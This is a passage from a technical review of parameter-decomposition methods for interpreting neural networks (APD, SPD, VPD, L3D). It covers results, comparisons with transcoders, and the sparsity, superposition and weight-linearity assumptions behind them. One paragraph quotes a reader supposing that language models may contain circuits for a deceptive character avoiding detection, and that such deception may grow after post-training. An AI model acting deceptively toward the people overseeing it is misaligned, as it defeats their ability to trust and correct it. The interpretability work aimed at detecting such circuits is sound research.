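Small differences in cross-entropy are hard to judge because a model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also report "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training compute that the target model had used when its loss equalled the decomposed model's. A value of 10% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the target model did a tenth of the way through its training.

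| What runs | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover weights | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All subcomponents, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
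| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Leaving out the small leftover matrices raises the loss by only 0.01, but this gives the same loss as training with 18% less compute. Keeping only the subcomponents that the method identifies as important gives the same loss as training with about 12% of the compute. The second figure matters most for explaining an output by its subcomponents, because it measures how accurate the explanation is on its own.

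Oddly, random masks do better than exact removal, even though removal at a threshold of zero keeps the same important subcomponents whole. This is probably because training uses random and adversarial masks but never simply removes all the unimportant subcomponents. The researchers could have added a loss term for this, but they left it out because the method can then reach almost perfect reconstruction without capturing more of the model's computation. Their figures are lower than they could have been, but they more accurately reflect how much of the computation the method captures.

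For comparison, the paper cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing all 24 matrices of its model, which is a harder task. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because it depends on how efficiently each original model used its compute. On the strictest rows of the table, VPD loses more than nine tenths of the training compute, which is Bushnaq's own criticism of sparse autoencoders.

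Masks chosen to be harmful reduce accuracy more than random ones. The KL divergence from the original output is about 0.24 under random masks and 0.83 under masks found by a 20-step search, and longer searches find masks that are far more harmful.

### The comparison with transcoders

Any method that explains a model using a few active parts must trade off accuracy against the number of parts. To compare VPD with activation-based methods on this trade-off, the researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same language model. They then replaced the neurons of all four layers at once and measured how much cross-entropy rose.

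Active parts are hard to count fairly. VPD needs at least two subcomponents to describe a step through the neurons, one for the matrix leading in and one for the matrix leading out, while a transcoder can do it with a single feature. A cross-layer feature, however, writes to several layers. The researchers counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer, and total parameters in the active parts. VPD had the lower loss at a given level of sparsity by all three measures.

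However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. This gives VPD an advantage in a test of the output. When the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD lost its lead.

The transcoders' performance depends on whether they read the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders below them. Per-layer transcoders trained and run on original activations raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18, and by 0.23 with 16 active features per layer, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. When transcoders trained on original activations ran on activations with errors, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with errors raised the cross-entropy by 1.6 to 2.2 when they ran on original activations. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32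 and 0.42 in every setup.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does. The sharp failures support this, because a faithful copy of a layer should work about equally well in both setups. VPD's stability could come from the fact that its pieces are taken from the layer's own weights, but it could also come from training under many different partial removals, while each transcoder trained in only one setup. A transcoder trained on a mixture of setups would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison does not include one. The transcoders also trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD trained on about 13 billion (400,000 steps of 64 sequences of 512 tokens). Transcoders are much smaller and may need less training, but the results do not show which method is more accurate for the same effort.

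The researchers also tested whether people could make sense of the subcomponents, using a method called intruder detection. A language model is given several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task is easier when the active texts have more in common.

Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained on activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output, when causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. Without this cut-off, the subcomponents' scores were much lower. The researchers defend the cut-off because it barely affects accuracy (a cross-entropy of 2.95 instead of 2.94), so the small importances contribute little. A more basic limit is that the test measures whether the texts resemble each other, which does not prove that the network uses the part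 in question. The texts for a subcomponent also depend on the large importance network, which takes input from every layer and from the tokens on both sides, whereas a transcoder feature depends on one layer's activations at one token.

### Tracing one prediction

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers froze the subcomponents and looked for the smallest set that preserves this prediction. When they simply removed everything outside the set, six subcomponents were enough. Four of them use attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two, in the third layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

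The six subcomponents predict the right word, "her", with a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own, because they leave out the computation that makes the model less certain. When the researchers searched for harmful masks on the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 14 subcomponents chosen with random masks failed the same test.

Repeating the selection under harmful masks produced a set of 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. This set still contains the two paths, along with much else that the researchers did not try to explain in full. The smaller set still describes something real, since it also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", but it leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on most methods for finding the part of a network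 responsible for a behaviour, because those methods use random removals or none beyond the one that defines the set.

A drawback of the stricter test is that the explanation for a single word has 150 parts. The links between these parts are also uncertain because the researchers estimate them with gradients, which can be misleading in the same way as APD's attributions.

### Attention spread over several heads

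VPD treats attention matrices like any others, so it can find computations that several heads share, which transcoders and sparse autoencoders have struggled with. The clearest example in the paper is attending to the previous token, which most language models do. In this model, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

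A head decides how much a token attends to an earlier one by computing a score from the query and key matrices. If both matrices are sums of rank-one subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs, each made of one query subcomponent $q$ and one key subcomponent $k$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{q,k} (v_q \cdot x)\,\big(u_q^\top R_\tau\, u_k\big)\,(v_k \cdot x')$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the token that attends, and $x'$ is the activation at the earlier token. The outer factors measure how strongly each activation lies along its read direction. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, which enters through a rotation $R_\tau$. The write directions $u_q$ and $u_k$ have a separate part for each head, so one pair can act in several heads.

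The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. One pair stands out, with a query subcomponent that matters on 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent that matters on 99.8%. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

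The weights and the removal test agree, which makes this one of the paper's stronger results. The heads also seem to read largely different information from the previous token, which would let the layer carry more information than a single head could, but the evidence for this is weaker.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines and matters on 16% of tokens. This second pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads.

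The model needs the previous-token pair almost everywhere, so its use is not sparse. A reader commenting on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues thought the method depended on components that affect only a few tokens. One of the researchers cited this pair as a counterexample, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

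### Changing every emoticon

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. The researchers tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". A colon has many other uses, so the edit could not target every colon. In the matrix leading out of the third layer's neurons, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

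They changed one of the six. They kept its read direction $v$, so that it still responds to the same texts, and replaced its write direction $u$ with the direction $\hat u_o$ that raises the score of the token "o":

$$W' = W - u v^\top - \alpha\, \hat u_o v^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. It has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading, $v \cdot x$, is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel and the score of "o" goes up. With $\alpha = 3$, the model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit took no training.

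For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They trained the LoRAs to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon without changing predictions at other tokens. To measure side effects, they compared the edited model's output with the original's on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and on all tokens in the wider data where the subcomponent is unimportant.

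A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but more in the wider data. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the task cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents for them alone. They expect better edits to be possible because they used the first technique they tried.

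According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the edit shows that VPD identifies real machinery in the model. It does show that this subcomponent has a specific effect, predictable from its description. But the researchers measured the probability of "o" only at tokens where the subcomponent is active, so an emoticon that it misses would not count against the edit. The decomposition also helped the LoRAs, because the researchers used the same subcomponent to select the training examples. Someone without a decomposition would have had to find and label those 947 examples in another way. So the result provides little evidence on whether VPD is the more efficient way to edit a model, though it suggests that VPD can help find the right examples.

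Training and decomposition can also be combined more directly. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same 67-million-parameter model through its subcomponents. Performance improved immediately when the author switched to training a single subcomponent, the only one whose description mentioned only German. This is one informal case, but it suggests using the descriptions to choose which weights to change and gradient descent to work out the change.

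## Whether the sparsity assumption has only been moved

Parameter decomposition grew out of doubts about activation sparsity, but it too relies on sparsity to choose one description of a network over another. A sceptic can therefore argue that the researchers have kept the old assumption and applied it to weights.

### A sparse autoencoder for the weights?

Filan's first impression of attribution-based parameter decomposition was that it was "almost just a sparse autoencoder for the network". Sharkey agreed that the two have a lot in common. Both methods are meant to give a description made of as few objects as possible, in the hope that each will be simple enough to understand. Sharkey preferred parameter decomposition because it deals with the network's computations rather than their results.

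Both methods also have to choose among infinitely many possible decompositions. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty selects one way to write a layer's activations as sums of directions. Parameter decomposition uses minimality and the ablation tests to select one way to split a weight matrix, because faithfulness alone doesn't determine the split. In both cases the researcher decides how heavily to penalise active parts, and a heavier penalty gives a sparser answer. A sparse result, such as VPD's 205 subcomponents per token, is therefore weak evidence that the network itself is sparse.

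Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses its mechanisms sparsely, or at least doesn't use them all by the same amount. The weaker assumption is much easier to accept, but it isn't enough for the method. If every mechanism contributed to every output in varying amounts, the network would satisfy this assumption, yet ablating any mechanism would change the output. The researchers acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree, although their predictor mostly sorts subcomponents into important and unimportant ones. They suggest training it to offer a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and accurate.

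Filan also asked why APD minimises the number of components per input and not the total number. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, although the network does the same thing on both. The count per input is three whether or not the two sets are merged, so minimising it gives no reason to merge them. Sharkey answered that training pushes each set to imitate the network, so the sets should converge if the network really uses the same parts on both inputs. Filan pointed out that this only works if the network has such parts. Later methods handle the example better because their random masks would leave 2, 4 and 6 partly on while 1, 3 and 5 do the computation. The network would then do the same job more than once, and its output would change.

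Critics of sparse autoencoders also complain that sparsity is only a stand-in for what researchers want, and this complaint also applies to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, including its nonlinear steps, but VPD searches for a short description of the weights that matter on each input. They call this "merely a proxy measure".

### Three answers to the sceptic

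The researchers' first answer is that a network without sparse use would have no separate parts for any method to find, which is also why they assume sparse use. If they are right, objecting to sparse use means objecting to reverse engineering in general, and users of sparse autoencoders could not consistently do that.

This argument shows that VPD needs a network's parts to be used sparsely, but not that understanding the network requires this. A program that sorts a list and then prints it runs both steps on every input, but sorting and printing are still separate parts. A network could likewise have separate parts without using any of them sparsely. It would lack only the evidence that VPD uses to tell the parts of a matrix apart.

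A better answer is that components can be used sparsely even when a sparse autoencoder would describe the activations badly. *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post by Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, who also worked on APD, shows how to pack many small networks into a large one. Each small network gets its own region of the large network's activation space, and the region is active only when its small network runs. Within the region, the small network's variables don't have to be sparse or correspond to single directions. An autoencoder would search the region for sparse directions that might not exist, whereas a parameter decomposition could treat the whole small network as one component.

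The remaining answer is that parameter decomposition limits how a description can be wrong. A transcoder replaces part of a network with a much wider layer, often with a different kind of nonlinear unit, so it can carry out computations that the original could not. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a researcher therefore needs a fairly clear idea of the network's computation in advance to choose the right replacement. Parameter components avoid this problem because they are, in effect, different coordinates for the same weights, and any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had.

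This is an advantage because it rules out many wrong descriptions before training starts, but it doesn't rule out enough of them. Splitting the small matrix $W_1$ by rows and splitting it by columns both stay within the original architecture, so choosing between them requires another criterion. In parameter decomposition, that criterion is mostly sparse use.

### Mechanisms that are almost always in use

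In the LessWrong discussion of the VPD paper in May 2026, the reader who asked about components that affect only a few tokens guessed that the circuits most worth interpreting are useful on many tokens, such as circuits for a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught, or for reasoning that steers a story towards a happy ending. In a model that has only learned to predict text, such circuits might be active on about 1 token in 10,000. If they were driving dangerous deception, they would probably be active far more often after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The reader didn't think that transformers are very sparse in general, but thought that small ones might still have satisfying sparse explanations, because the world they learn about probably has them.

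The researcher who replied did not know whether VPD could currently separate two very frequently used circuits in practice. In theory it should, because separating them lowers the training loss. The one exception the researcher gave was circuits that the network only ever uses together.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that a matrix contains two mechanisms, $u_1 v_1^\top$ and $u_2 v_2^\top$, whose read directions are at right angles. The same matrix is also the sum of two mixed pieces:

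$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top$$

If the input lies along $v_1$, the left-hand split needs only its first piece. The right-hand split needs both, because each of its pieces adds an unwanted $u_2$ component, and these components cancel only when both pieces are present. The same is true for $v_2$, so the right-hand split needs two pieces whenever the network uses either mechanism.

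If the network uses each mechanism on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently of the other, then separate subcomponents for the two mechanisms give an average of $2f$ active subcomponents per token. The two mixed subcomponents are both active whenever either mechanism is in use, which happens on a fraction $2f - f^2$ of tokens, so they give an average of $4f - 2f^2$.

| Share of tokens that use each mechanism | Kept apart | Mixed | Extra cost of mixing |
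|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0398 | 99% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 1% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | none |

Mixing the mechanisms always increases the penalty by a fraction $1 - f$. This nearly doubles the penalty for rare mechanisms, but when each mechanism is used on 99% of tokens, the increase is only 1%, or 0.02 subcomponents per token, and a slight difference in reconstruction error could outweigh it. VPD's extra penalty on frequently used subcomponents hardly helps, since it raises the 1% to about 1.1% for a batch of the size that Bushnaq and colleagues used. So sparse use not only makes descriptions shorter but is also the evidence used to identify the parts, and this evidence disappears as use becomes dense.

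The researcher's exception also follows from this arithmetic. If the network always uses the two mechanisms together, both descriptions have length $2f$, even when $f$ is tiny. This case is less troubling because, under the description-length argument behind APD, two such pieces would count as a single mechanism of rank two.

The researcher's counterexample, the pair that directs attention to the previous token, is weaker than it looks. Its two subcomponents both matter on nearly every token, but they belong to different matrices, and VPD never mixes pieces from different matrices. Within the key matrix, the competing subcomponent that responds to punctuation matters on only 16% of tokens. If the two were independent, keeping them apart would take 1.16 subcomponents per token and mixing them would take 2.00, so this is an easy case. The pair shows that VPD can find one dense mechanism among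 sparser ones, but not that it can separate two dense mechanisms in the same matrix, which is harder.

How densely a network uses a mechanism also depends on the texts a researcher chooses. Adding texts on which a deceptive circuit is inactive would lower its $f$ and make it easier to separate. But someone who doesn't yet know what the circuit does would have to guess which texts those are.

### What theory says about sparse use

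The assumption of sparse use would be better justified if it followed from a good theory of how networks compute. The most relevant theory is about computation in superposition, in which a network performs more separate computations than it has neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) first considered a network that must report, for every pair of $m$ binary features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. They showed that one layer can do this approximately with a number of neurons that grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, which is 100 for 1,000 features if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. They then extended the construction to deeper networks by adding layers that correct the accumulated errors.

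*Circuits in Superposition* replaced the logical operations with arbitrary small networks. It concluded that the number of small networks that fit in a large network depends on how many weights the large network has, not how many neurons. In this construction, the large network's weights are a sum of vectors, one for each small network, so Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that it might be possible to recover the small networks from the weights. They mentioned that Apollo Research was already trying.

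The original error calculation turned out to be wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grew too quickly. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* (2025), by Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq, fixes this with a different construction. If the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each small circuit has $d$, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

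$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

again without constants and logarithmic factors. Take a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and circuits that are 8 neurons wide. Giving every circuit its own neurons leaves room for 384 of them. The formula gives about 147,000 circuits if one is active at a time, 1,475 if ten are, and 369 if twenty are. With twenty active circuits, then, superposition no longer gains anything. The missing constants could move this point a long way, but the dependence on $z$ is steep, so a network can only benefit much from superposition if it uses few of its circuits at once.

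However, the theory assumes that circuits are used sparsely and does not derive it. Linsefors and Bushnaq list the limit on active circuits as their first assumption. At most, one can infer that if trained networks compute in superposition as these constructions do, they probably use their circuits sparsely. *Circuits in Superposition* says nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that encourages such circuits. It also describes what a network could do, not what training would produce.

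The corrected theory also suggests that unused circuits still have some effect. Their activations are zero, but their weights remain, so signals from the active circuits leak into them and come back to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. This noise is the largest source of error in the construction. Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly describe inactive circuits as somewhat involved in the output, and a description that leaves them out as mostly faithful. Sparse use is therefore only approximately true, even in the theory.

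The theory is difficult to put into practice at a small scale. *Rotations in superposition* (2025) describes a network built by hand with the same construction. The network copies the signal indicating that a circuit is on across six pairs of neurons to help average out noise. More copies would help further, but in a network this small they would force some circuits to share more than one neuron, which the error calculation doesn't allow.

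### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, proves limits on how many features a given number of neurons can compute in parallel, and gives constructions that work within those limits. According to the paper, later work found one of these constructions in small networks with standard training.

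*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025) reports that another network, trained on the pairs task of Hänni and colleagues, found an unexpected solution in which every neuron helps to compute every output. The theoretical solution uses a few neurons for each output. A later paper on the same task, *Compressed Computation* (2025), notes that its model had plenty of weights and was short only of neurons. The trained network's solution is compatible with sparse use, since a mechanism can involve every neuron and still matter on few inputs. It counts against Linsefors's expectation that each circuit will use a small share of the neurons, although that expectation was for networks with several layers.

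The toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons seemed to be further evidence until *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to the way its direct path mixes the inputs. Training it is equivalent to training a plain layer of neurons to output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of the other inputs into each output. A network without superposition could compute 50 functions exactly and ignore the rest. The mean squared error on an ignored function is 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. On sparse inputs, the trained network did better than this, but when the researchers continued training it on clean targets, without $M$, its error immediately returned to 0.083.

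Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both APD and this critique, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct path, so that $M$ was zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Four errors of 0.5 give the same squared loss as a single error of 1, but only a quarter of the fourth-power loss. The network therefore gets a lower loss by computing every function roughly than by computing half of them perfectly.

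With the squared loss, the network still learned 50 of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With every larger exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. The best alternative without superposition had 26 times the fourth-power loss of the trained network.

They also worked out how the network does it. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, a "codeword", and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximately undo this encoding. When they moved the activations caused by one input onto another input's codeword, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. A simplified network with the same codewords, but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. The arrangement resembles the random codes in the theory of Hänni and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim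 also cite a concurrent study in which a network with a different task learned similar codes.

So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a single layer. But language models don't train on a fourth-power loss, and a one-layer network doesn't have the noise that dominates the corrected theory. The researchers also set the sparsity themselves, making each input nonzero only 2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what a network may learn when few of its functions matter at once, but not whether few matter at once on ordinary text.

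### Weaker, derived or testable

One unproven assumption can be better founded than another. It may be weaker, and so hold in more cases. It may follow from a theory with independent support. Or a test could show it to be false, so that passing the test would be evidence for it.

Sparse use requires less of activations, which can be dense. But it is not a weaker assumption overall, because neither it nor the sparsity assumption behind sparse autoencoders implies the other. Unlike sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition also needs to assume that mechanisms add together as weights and that low-rank pieces are simple.

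The theoretical support for both assumptions is similar, because superposition works well only if few things are active at once. The evidence that real networks meet this condition is, if anything, better for activations. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of language models, whereas the evidence for computation in superposition comes from small networks. There is also some common-sense support for sparse use. Most stored facts are irrelevant to most sentences, so a model that knows many facts can't need them all at once. This argument is weaker for general skills such as grammar, which a model may use on nearly every token.

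The clearest advantage of assuming sparse use is that it is easier to test. It predicts that removing any amount of the unimportant pieces will leave the output nearly unchanged. If that prediction fails, an odd replacement value can't be the cause, because ablating weights doesn't require one. VPD can also show that a network isn't sparse, by returning a high count for one that uses everything, whereas an autoencoder that keeps 32 features active will give a count of 32 for any data.

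On the language model, the result so far is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful masks on the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and the damage grew with the length of the search:

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. So the long searches do far more damage than replacing the model with uniform guesses would. Some of this may be harmless interference of the kind the theory predicts, and very precise combinations of masks are unlikely to occur in practice. But the researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Without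 a threshold chosen in advance, it is hard to say what result would be evidence against sparse use.

A test with a known answer avoids this difficulty. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD, SPD and other interpretability methods on their network. They know its codewords, so they can check whether a decomposition finds them.

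## Two further assumptions: mechanisms add up, and low rank means simple

Even if a network needs only a few of its mechanisms on each input, parameter decomposition can recover them only if two further assumptions hold. The mechanisms' weights must add up to the network's weights, and low-rank mechanisms must be simple.

### Three mechanisms, seven sets of weights

Braun and colleagues call the first assumption parameter linearity, and other researchers call it weight linearity. Stefan Heimersheim, who helped to design APD, has compared it with mechanistic faithfulness, using a network that has three mechanisms, A, B and C. Mechanistic faithfulness requires only that some set of weights exists for each way of removing mechanisms: $\theta_{ABC}$ for the whole network, $\theta_{AB}$ for the network without C, and so on down to $\theta_A$ for A alone. Weight linearity also requires that these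 weights be sums:

$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C$$

Three mechanisms can occur in seven combinations, and 20 mechanisms in more than a million. If mechanisms add linearly, 20 vectors determine the weights for all of these combinations, which a researcher would otherwise have to find separately. This makes the assumption convenient, but it is not evidence that trained networks satisfy it.

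The weaker requirement can hold without the stronger one. For example, a hypothetical neuron should switch on when either of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is present. It adds the inputs and subtracts 0.5 so that a little noise doesn't set it off, which gives it weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. A neuron that detects only the first input would have weights of 1 and 0, and one that detects only the second would have weights of 0 and 1, both with the same bias. All three neurons work. But the two single detectors add up to a neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. When only one input is present, that neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't switch on.

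Making the threshold a separate component, as APD does with all of a network's biases, lets the mechanisms add up again. But the network needs that component on every input, so restoring linearity makes component use somewhat less sparse.

Heimersheim's argument against linearity is more general. A ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, because removing them shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. In the eight-weight network, the second neuron gives 2 on the input (3, 1), but its weights on the first and second inputs would separately give 3 and 0. Keeping both weights in one piece solves the problem in this network. But a neuron in a language model takes a mixture of a great many directions as input, and if they all had to stay in one piece, the decomposition would return the neuron itself. Heimersheim concludes that only quite unusual weights would let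 the mechanisms work independently.

The early successes of parameter decomposition do little to settle this. In the toy model of superposition and in the network that Braun and colleagues built by hand, each weight belongs to exactly one component, so the components add up trivially. Heimersheim found these cases very unsatisfactory for that reason, and at the time knew of no trained network that computed in superposition. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained in 2026 seems to compute in superposition, but it is an easy test of linearity. Its 100 inputs arrive on separate coordinates, so its input matrix is the sum of 100 columns, and each column has no effect while its input is zero. A harder test would need several layers, with signals that arrive along overlapping directions.

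### Why the developers expect mechanisms to add up

The main reason for assuming that mechanisms add up is theoretical. In the constructions of *Circuits in Superposition* and related work, the weights of the small circuits add up to the weights of the large network, and removing unused circuits causes an error no larger than the noise that superposition already causes. In the LessWrong discussion of SPD, one of its developers wrote that every general account of computation in superposition they had been able to devise had this property. Braun and colleagues call this a tentative basis for expecting the same of real models, and say that whether real models have the property is an empirical question.

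However, a common intuition is that if a network uses the same weights for many computations, the pieces for those computations should sum to more than the network. Transcoders seem to support this. Heimersheim gives the example of a transcoder that breaks a 768 by 3,072 matrix into 24,576 features, whose pieces would sum to a much larger matrix than the original.

The developers answer that parameter space has far more room than activation space. A 768-dimensional activation space holds only 768 independent directions, so the directions in a dictionary of 24,576 must overlap heavily. The matrix has about 2.36 million weights, so there can be 2.36 million independent matrices of that shape. In the comments under Apollo Research's announcement of APD, one of the researchers argued that the theory of circuits in superposition and information theory both suggest that a network cannot have more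 mechanisms than weights. If so, requiring mechanisms to add up would not rule out anything the network might contain, and it would make it much harder for a decomposition to introduce structure that isn't in the network.

This argument shows that a network has enough parameters for its mechanisms to add up, but not that they do. The neuron that detects either of two inputs has three parameters and only two detectors, yet the detectors add up only if we treat the threshold as a separate piece.

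The pieces that add up to the weights may also differ from the functions a person would list. For example, a network might have to report which pairs of 1,000 features are present using 100 neurons, which is roughly the number the theory suggests. Its input matrix has 100,000 weights, but there are 499,500 pairs, so the matrix cannot hold an independent vector for each pair. The matrix splits naturally into 1,000 columns, one per feature, and each column helps with 999 pairs. A decomposition into columns would be correct, but each piece would read a single feature and none would compute a pair.

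A commenter under the same announcement suggested a different kind of evidence, from task arithmetic. Researchers in that field subtract a model's original weights from those of a fine-tuned copy, then add or subtract the difference to change what a model can do. The commenter added that some follow-up work identifies conditions under which linearity is more likely. One of APD's developers agreed that such results suggest linearity in weight space, and said that similar observations from several areas had informed APD. But the developer saw task arithmetic as mainly concerned with editing models and comparing similar ones, whereas APD has to take apart a single network.

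Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a short way from a network that already works, and almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. The components of a parameter decomposition have to add up to the full weights starting from zero, a distance over which that approximation may not hold.

Adversarial parameter decomposition doesn't show whether mechanisms add up either, because its Delta component makes the pieces sum exactly to the network's weights by construction. The assumption then becomes that one can remove unimportant pieces in any combination without harm. When a long search finds masks that ruin the language model's output, the mechanisms may not add up, the network may use more of them than the decomposition allows, or training may have missed the right pieces. The ablation test alone can't distinguish these explanations.

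### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

A method that looks for mechanisms in parameter space need not assume that they sum to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, reconstruct gradients instead. Their method, L3D, takes an input $x$ and the network's output $y_r$ on another, randomly chosen input. It measures the divergence $D$ between the two outputs and computes how $D$ would change if each weight changed slightly:

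$$G = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big)\Big|_{W = W_0}$$

$W_0$ is the trained weights, and $G$ has one entry for each weight. L3D learns a set of directions in parameter space so that a few of them can reconstruct $G$ for any one pair. In the experiments, it kept the largest 10% of the coefficients in each batch. It trains the directions to minimise the reconstruction error relative to the gradient's length, $\|G - \hat G\| / \|G\|$.

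Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform reference output, which would ignore what the network normally produces, and the average output, which might blur correlations between output values. All three choices gave reasonable results on toy models in early tests.

L3D's directions all have length one, and each works equally well with either sign. Each direction is a way to change the weights that affects the network's behavior on some inputs and not others, so there is no reason for the directions to add up to the network's weights.

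L3D recovered the five features of the toy model of superposition, with a reconstruction error of 19% that Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference. A harder test used a network with ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs. Each output was a different mixture of the inputs, so the circuits for different inputs had to share weights. L3D found one direction for each input, with an error of 6.4%. The mixing coefficients derived from these directions closely matched the true ones ($r^2$ = 0.92).

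For a network with four hidden layers that squares each of five inputs, the method again found one direction for each input, but the error was 32%. Much of that error probably comes from the 10% limit, which allows less than one of the five directions per sample. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the corresponding output, even over fairly large distances.

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a small language model into 100 directions. Among the examples they selected, one direction mattered after "Thank" and mainly affected the score of "you", while another mattered after phrases such as "Lily and" and affected the scores of other names. They judged most of the 100 directions interpretable, though the reconstruction error was 40%.

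Instead of assuming that mechanisms add up from zero, L3D assumes that small changes to the trained weights reveal them. APD's attributions also rely on gradients as local approximations, and can go wrong for the same reason. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that such approximations work as well as they do. They suspect that large models have many more parameters than they need, and warn that a different training algorithm might remove this excess. Researchers also can't run the network on L3D's directions alone and check the output, as they can with weight components, so L3D avoids assuming weight linearity but doesn't test it.

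### Why rank depends on the layers

The second assumption is that a component is simple if its matrices have low rank. APD, SPD and VPD all assume this, but rank is a property of a matrix, and how many matrices a computation passes through depends on how the network divides into layers.

Suppose a function needs one rank-one piece in the matrix leading into a layer of neurons and another in the matrix leading out, for a total rank of 2. If a second network spreads the same function over the neurons of two layers, the total rank is 4. Under APD's description-length formula, with 1,024 components and 8 bits per unit of rank, the component takes 10 + 16 = 26 bits in the first network and 10 + 32 = 42 in the second, although both compute the same function.

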